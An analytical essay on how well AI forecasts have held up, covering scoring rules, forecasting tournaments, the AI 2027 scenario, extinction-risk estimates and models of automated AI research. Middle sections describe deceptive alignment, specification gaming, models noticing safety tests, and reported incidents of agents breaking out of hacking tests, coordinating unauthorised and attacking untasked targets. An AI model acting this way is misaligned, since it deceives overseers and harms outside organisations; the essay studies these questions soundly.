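score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they really think. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance and reports p, she should expect a score of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p².

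| She reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The same holds for any belief q, because the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Exaggerating to sound bold or hedging therefore worsens her score on average.

One score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster can be unlucky. Over many forecasts, people can also check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. But a calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21, and one who can tell wet days from dry ones will do better.

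### Radiologists and mathematicians

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outpace human abilities. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the prediction.

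Hinton's remark, as Prospect quotes it, included no probability or deadline, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It also combined a claim about capability with advice about jobs, and the advice only follows if software that reads scans well makes radiologists unnecessary. Mayo's hiring counts against the advice but doesn't show how well the software reads scans. Mayo is also just one rich hospital and can't stand for the whole profession, but it adopted the technology eagerly, so it should have been a favourable case for Hinton.

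A much better record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had already proved unusually accurate on other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers had become clear. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened on the four questions about AI progress.

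| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so a single surprise could be bad luck. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck, although they are not independent, since advances in language models contributed to all four.

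The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did. The median forecasts were $4.50 a kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

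Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably better than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend. This gives some support to projecting the trends in charts like METR's, at least a few years ahead.

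### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story, but it contains enough numerical predictions to check. In early 2026, its writers graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

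That figure depends on how the group combined the numbers. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all fifteen gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group preferred to average within each category before combining the categories, because it considers computing power less informative than the capabilities it makes possible.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
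|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

Because some SWE-bench problems are faulty, honest work can score at most about 84% on the benchmark. The SWE-bench forecast was slightly higher than that. Models were still scoring far below 84% in mid-2025, so these faults probably explain only part of the forecast's error.

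The result for METR's 80% time horizon also shows why the record matters. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from one of the forecasters' own model runs from April 2025, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published at the time, which contained an error. Less scrupulous forecasters could have reported only the first comparison.

The scenario's background descriptions are harder to grade. The AI Futures Project judges most of them to be on pace, including its description of agents that impress in demonstrations but often fail in use. It concedes that its description of how companies train models was already true when it was published, so it deserves little credit for that one. The scenario also put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, while the group now estimates the lead at 0 to 2 months. A reader complained in a comment on the post that nobody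 could check even this without knowing which company was supposed to be leading.

The group uses the 0.65 to calculate new dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which puts the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on, so it moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

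Some of the scenario's numbers for 2026 can already be compared with news reports. The scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the reports are right, revenue is again higher than in the scenario and valuation is lower.

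The scenario's successful predictions are about the near term, on which Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed with its writers. It is too early to test the disputed prediction that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year or two. Accurate early predictions make the writers more credible about the pace of AI, but add much less to their credibility about how the scenario ends.

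### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The most disputed forecasts are about existential risk, meaning here the chance that AI causes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable for governments to use. They say that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of certain models, owes them reasons they can examine, not just a probability. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts.

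Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but that this estimate would describe existing AI rather than superintelligent AI.

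A reliable theory can substitute for past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can calculate how often large ones should occur and how large one must be to cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when AGI will be possible by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

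The remaining option is judgement, and experts disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a contemporary account, the organisers had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but this mostly didn't happen.

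Forecasters' accuracy since then gives little help in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if people must use these numbers, they should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had beaten subject experts in earlier research. The later results weaken that advice, since the superforecasters did worse on AI progress, but they don't reverse it, because someone can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about long-term risk.

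### Could a track record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that no record of past forecasts could reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only about one part in three million on average, which is far smaller than the variation due to chance. They calculate that showing which forecaster is better would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

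Those totals come from comparing averages across all forecasts, with the two people answering different questions. A simpler check, which looks only at the cases in which someone said 1%, needs far fewer forecasts. Out of 2,000 such cases, about 20 should happen, but for the cautious forecaster only about 10 would. If he said 1% about things whose true chance was one in a million, 300 cases with none happening would be enough to arouse suspicion, since with a true 1% chance at least one would happen about 95% of the time.

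A forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks can be detected, at least on rare events that come up often enough. Nobody can run this check on human extinction, and a person who is careful about rare floods may still exaggerate the danger of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to aim high, since anyone who says 0% about something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

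### Replies to the case against the numbers

A reader's comment below the essay points out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities unreliable, but they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Their essay gives no good answer. They say that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom, but that principle is not evidence that the risk is low.

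Defenders of probabilities also argue that everyone who takes a position on AI has some rough idea of the odds, and that words such as "negligible" express it less clearly than a number would. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a number when they discuss Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That implies a figure near 0.015%, which rests on no better method than hers.

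Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that experts are mostly ignorant about AI catastrophe and that a single probability hides how ignorant they are. In his example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, which he calls a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between the two represents what you don't know, and you would hide it if you gave the chance of a star as 1/3, based only on the sides you have seen.

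For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance. Both people in this table would say "25%" if asked for a single probability.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

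The confident expert claims to know a lot about the future, while the ignorant one has little evidence either way and can't rule out a catastrophe. A government might reasonably pay the ignorant expert to find out more. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people answering different versions of the question. Officials could discover this by asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

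The extra numbers are as subjective as the single one, though, and it isn't obvious how anyone would score them afterwards. Lohn's method describes ignorance better but doesn't reduce it. His paper and the 2024 essay agree on more than their titles suggest, since both reject using a single probability of extinction in a cost-benefit calculation. Neither shows that the danger is small. To judge its size, readers have to examine the arguments behind the numbers.

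### Trends and thought experiments

Those arguments mostly describe how a kind of system would behave if someone built it. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to them. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that no current machine could act out. A famous one is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI so intent on making paperclips that it uses up everything else. In Steinhardt's experience, people committed to the Engineering approach find those who take the Philosophy approach confused, while people committed to the Philosophy approach consider most of the engineering work irrelevant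 to long-term safety.

Steinhardt came from the engineering side but no longer trusted pure extrapolation. His *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. In AI, cheap storage made it practical to learn from data, and later more computing power let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do tasks after seeing only a few examples, although nobody had trained them to do this. In 2021 researchers described small networks that memorised a set of mathematical puzzles within 1,000 training steps but failed on almost all new ones. By a million steps, the networks solved nearly all the new ones.

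Steinhardt dates these shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If they are becoming more frequent, someone who extrapolates faithfully should expect trends to break. His list has only four cases, and he admits that it probably suffers from selection bias and favours recent events. A reader objected that experiments had revealed all these surprises, and asked for evidence that philosophy gives better predictions. Steinhardt answered that philosophy deserved more than the 5% weight he thought most of his colleagues gave it, but that he didn't claim it was superior.

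He puts rough figures on this in *Anchor Weights for ML*. Good forecasters usually average over several ways of looking at a question, so he gives a weight of 4 to current AI systems, 3 to complex systems in general, and 2 to thought experiments. He thinks reversing the ratio between current systems and thought experiments is also defensible, but that 5 to 1 in either direction is not. One commenter said that such weights mean little without a particular question, which seems right. There is good reason to rely almost entirely on current systems when forecasting next year's test scores, but not when asking about machines that surpass people at everything.

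Steinhardt uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of uranium, to show how the two approaches can work together. Left alone, a pile of 57 layers would have killed everyone nearby, while a pile of 56 would have done nothing. An observer with no theory could have watched 56 layers go on safely and felt reassured. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful monitoring, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. Steinhardt writes in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* that AI researchers have neither a comparable theory nor an equivalent of the rods. Fermi's theory was useful only because physicists had tested it, so the example also counts against relying on thought experiments alone.

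### The machine that behaves until it is released

In the same post, Steinhardt works through a thought experiment known as deceptive alignment. He imagines a model in training whose goal differs from what its designers reward. After each action, the training process adjusts the model to make rewarded actions more likely. The imagined model also plans far ahead and understands this process.

If a model with its own goal acts on that goal during training, the designers' process will change it to pursue the goal less in future. The model can better achieve its goal by doing exactly what the designers want until training ends. Training then has nothing to correct, and the designers would see perfect behaviour until the model began following its own goal after release.

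Steinhardt at first found this story crazy, mainly because the models he knew couldn't plan or understand their own training. He later gave that reaction less weight, because both abilities are useful for many tasks and might well appear as models grow. But he kept other doubts. A model that shares its designers' goal would do as well in training as one that only pretends to, and nobody knows which kind training tends to produce. Models may also learn what their designers want before they are clever enough to scheme. Few agents, including humans, pursue a single fixed goal, and detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He concluded that the story was unlikely as written, but that something roughly like it might still happen.

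### Three early warnings

Thinkers with the Philosophy approach made several predictions of this kind before there were systems capable enough to test them properly. There is now a good deal of evidence about three of them.

One warning was that AI systems would game their objectives. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can end up pursuing the wrong thing. In specification gaming, the system exploits a flaw that the designers didn't foresee in their stated objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit the training. Shah and colleagues already describe specification gaming as commonly studied, so predicting later examples of it deserves only partial credit. Steinhardt made the bolder claim that more capable models would game their objectives more. He also expected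 better supervision to reduce the problem. Coding models that copied official fixes from a project's history fit his first expectation, because a weaker model might not have known where to look.

Another warning was that systems would notice when people were testing them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) combines this with gaming, in what it calls situationally-aware reward hacking, and examines whether anything in modern machine learning supported such arguments. Some support had appeared by 2025, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during a safety test that it thought someone was testing it. Such remarks make good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though they don't show that the model would behave worse elsewhere.

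The third warning was that agents would exceed the authority people had given them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that models from Anthropic had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

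In an experiment, the UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network before its release, with its cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is consistent with the view that the problem grows with ability. But completing an attack requires both the skill and the tendency to try, so Astra may simply have completed attacks that Sol would have attempted and failed. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

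These incidents show that software can do things its operators didn't tell it to do, and that agents can break out of their tests, which some people used to dismiss as science fiction. It is much less clear that the incidents confirm the larger theory behind the warnings. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. That looks like gaming an objective on a large scale, not like a machine hiding a goal of its own until release. The agents were also in a hacking test, where their task was to break into systems, and in Anthropic's cases people had set up the tests badly.

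Someone who regards AI agents as powerful but unreliable software might have expected some of them to stray out of bounds, but would have been less likely to predict that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would work together. The incidents therefore favour the people who issued the warnings, but less strongly than if the other side had expected none of this behaviour. Nobody outside the companies knows how many test runs passed without incident, so we can't estimate from the published cases how often agents behave this way.

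Even good test results leave many questions unanswered. Lohn mentions evidence that once models have deceived someone, they keep up the deception 85% of the time, but he points out that experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond.

### Arguments that have done less well

Other arguments from the same tradition have lost ground, including the claim that AI would have a "fast takeoff", going from little economic effect to transforming everything almost overnight. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Paul Christiano proposed a way to test this claim before any takeoff. He reasoned that if it is right, AI should earn relatively little beforehand. He guessed that "little" might mean anything from $10 million, which corresponds to ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion. When he wrote this, he expected about $1 billion of revenue in 2023, and he thought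 growth had already been large enough to matter to the argument.

His range covers six factors of ten. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff spreads her expectations evenly over them. News reports from August 2026 put annual revenue above $40 billion at OpenAI and above $65 billion at Anthropic, or more than $100 billion together. That rules out four of the six factors and leaves a third of her range. If an onlooker had thought her view and a gradual one equally likely, and the gradual view made such revenue almost certain, he should now give hers about 25%. This is a substantial drop, but its size depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread, and the basement version has lost far more probability than the rest.

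Some predictions about methods also look doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known people to argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A reader's summary below the post *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* says that he didn't expect existing approaches to machine learning to lead to AGI, while the post's author was more optimistic that they could. Results since then favour the post's author, but they will settle the question only if those methods reach AGI or clearly stop short of it. Deceptive alignment suggests that larger models should eventually behave less predictably in unfamiliar situations, but Steinhardt acknowledged in 2022 that the experiments he knew of pointed the other way.

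The central argument is I. J. Good's, that machines could design better machines, which could then design better ones still. Its strong form remains untested. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) contends that the argument's defenders assume a rate of growth they haven't justified. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may get smaller or harder to find. If every round brings half the gain of the one before, for example, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research today are relevant, but the argument depends on whether the gains shrink over many rounds that nobody has run yet.

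Ben Garfinkel supported the growth of AI safety as a field, but thought the classic arguments about AI risk needed far better analysis. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview carried by the Future of Humanity Institute, he said he would not feel comfortable urging others to leave good work for the field until that had been done. Those arguments had already led to millions of dollars in funding and influenced many people's career choices.

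### Counting the misses

Any school of thought can look prophetic if we list only what it got right. The three warnings above are a biased sample, because people remember them for having come true. To judge how impressive they are, we would need to know how many other warnings the same thinkers made.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt estimates that a hypothesis he can't strongly rule out after an hour's thought has at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other ways of looking at the question. That is a high chance for someone choosing which dangers to study. But at a 30% rate, about seven in ten such hypotheses would fail, and a writer who mentioned only the successes would seem to have been right every time.

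Vague predictions are harder to score. Steinhardt expects something that resembles deceptive alignment but differs in many details. This is honest and probably sensible, but it means that almost any strange behaviour could pass for a success. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down in advance which observations would count for or against their predictions, as *AI 2027* did with its numbers.

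Sceptics have also been wrong. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematical gold medal that it went on to earn, though people mention this far less often than Hinton's remark about radiologists. The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

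## Can new evidence settle the disagreement?

Forecasts that can be checked in 2030 will show who predicted the rest of this decade better. The results may not bring the two camps closer, because they mainly disagree about what happens once AI does most of the work of AI research. Companies already use AI for some of that work and publish figures about it, so AI research is the natural place to look for evidence that could change people's minds.

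### A workshop on AI research automation

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on using AI to develop better AI. Participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Larsen and Kapoor, and the Asterisk essay on the two camps' common ground grew out of the discussions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop's findings.

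Participants largely agreed about the present. AI companies use their best models, often before release, to build the next ones, and each generation takes over tasks that people used to do. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by hand. These anecdotes come from people who know which tasks suit the models. It is also hard to estimate an overall speed-up from them, since the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

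Participants with strong views about the future expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four of these pictures.

### Four models of automation

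In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first it might make research 20% more productive than it would be with people alone, and later 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. Some tasks are hard to automate for a while, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too. People gradually drop out of the work and stop understanding it.

The fizzle model starts the same way, but the research yields too little to sustain the improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 75% as long, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,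 Eth and Davidson (2025) think the evidence suggests that the feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns. Thorstad, criticizing I. J. Good's argument, says its defenders haven't shown this.

The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast AI becomes at that 80%, research as a whole can never go more than five times as fast, because people still do the other 20% at their old pace. For example, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people devise the research programmes and operate the data centres.

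In the expanding pie model, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

| Model | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, with a small speed-up | Enormous speed-ups, and AI far more capable than people |
| Fizzle | The same | AI does much of the research, but capabilities level off |
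| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up certain kinds of task | Progress depends on the tasks AI can't do, and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over some tasks, and people move to new ones | Progress may be very rapid, and people still find new work to do |

Early on, it is hard to tell which model is right from the overall speed-up in research alone. If AI makes a fifth of the work ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 22%, and the explosion model might begin with almost the same speed-up, 20%.

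### How each side explains contrary evidence

Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to use evidence to decide between the fast and slow views in advance, because people on each side can use their assumptions to explain away surprising results. They give the example of leading models struggling to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that performance will catch up once that software improves.

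People who expect fast progress point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, and argue that each automated task helps automate the next. Those who expect slow progress reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a case of the first kind. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he points to the rapid growth in time horizons and notes that much of AI researchers' work breaks down into tasks of a few hours. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A sceptic can accept all his measurements and still say that the hard part of research is choosing which tasks to do. In the July 2026 study, agents managed the engineering but not the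 research, which supports the sceptic's view.

Neither side's replies are unreasonable in themselves. Software around a model can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. People can also test the replies. If the connecting software is the problem, models should get much better at using computers soon after it improves. If they don't, the person who blamed the software should become less confident in the fast view. But he may instead blame another temporary obstacle, and nobody can show that he is being unfair unless he said beforehand what would count against his view.

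### How far evidence should move people

Even two perfectly fair people can look at the same evidence and go on disagreeing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a view is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 80% means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the view is right divided by its probability if the view is wrong. Suppose a believer gives the fast view 80% and a doubter gives it 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the believer's odds from 4 to 4.8, or about 83%.

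| Likelihood ratio | Believer, starting at 80% | Doubter, starting at 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 23% | 60 points |
| 10 | 98% | 71% | 26 points |

Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 makes both slightly more confident in the fast view and hardly changes the gap between them. Evidence with a ratio of 10 makes the doubter think the fast view is probably right. Weak evidence can add up to the same effect, but it takes about 13 independent pieces with a ratio of 1.2. Thirteen announcements from the same few companies would usually count for much less, since each repeats much of the last.

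The case is harder when people disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose AI's share of research rises quickly while overall progress continues at its old pace. The believer thinks this pattern is 1.5 times as likely if the fast view is right than if it is wrong, because the share has to grow before the pace can. The doubter thinks the reverse, because so much automation should have produced some acceleration by now. The believer moves from 80% to 86%, and the doubter from 20% to 14%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 60 percentage points to 71.

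The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they have the same prior beliefs and each knows what the other has concluded, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. The believer and the doubter don't meet it, because they began with different beliefs about the fast view and what it predicts.

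### Claude's share of the work

Something like the imagined case happened in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the effect takes evidence from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

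Outside measures of progress show no matching jump. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

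A believer in the fast view can reasonably reply that, by Amdahl's law, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time. For the pace to double, AI would have to remove half the work. All four models therefore allow for a steady pace at this stage, so observing one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The 26% is also weak evidence for an explosion, since AI's share grows early on in every model. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI would remain a minor tool in AI research.

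These figures could become more informative soon. If Claude's share of the work kept growing by 25 points every six months, it would pass half in February 2027. If progress still had not accelerated about a year later, the doubter's interpretation would be much stronger. This test is rough, because a quarter of the work may not account for a quarter of the time, and Claude may lead some projects that nobody would otherwise have started. The index also depends on how much computing power companies buy.

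The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. But the explosion model also includes bottlenecks, and its supporters would expect AI to take over the reviewing next. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of progress flattening so far. That is a weak reason, since progress in the fizzle model would also look healthy until it neared its limit.

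All the figures on Claude's share come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. If a company would announce an impressive number whichever view was right, outsiders can't use the announcement to decide between the views. The 26% figure is probably better evidence than such an announcement, because Anthropic published its method's main weakness along with it, but outsiders can't check what counted as leading.

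### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify in advance what evidence would bring opponents closer. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants considered whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which here covered an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

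Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and discussing the question online and in calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4 rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

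The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would rate the long-term risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the participants' rating would be if it didn't. The table gives the median answers for three of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
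|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A question labelled "AI writes AI" | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 20.7% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

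Of the cruxes, the question about METR would do the most to bring the groups together. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If evaluators did find these abilities, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

The "AI writes AI" question comes closest to what the CSET workshop discussed. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, they imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for the concerned group and 2.1 for the sceptics, so both groups regarded it as fairly weak evidence about catastrophe. Economic growth, which people often bring up in debates about AI, made no difference to the median member of either group. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and risk, and many didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising.

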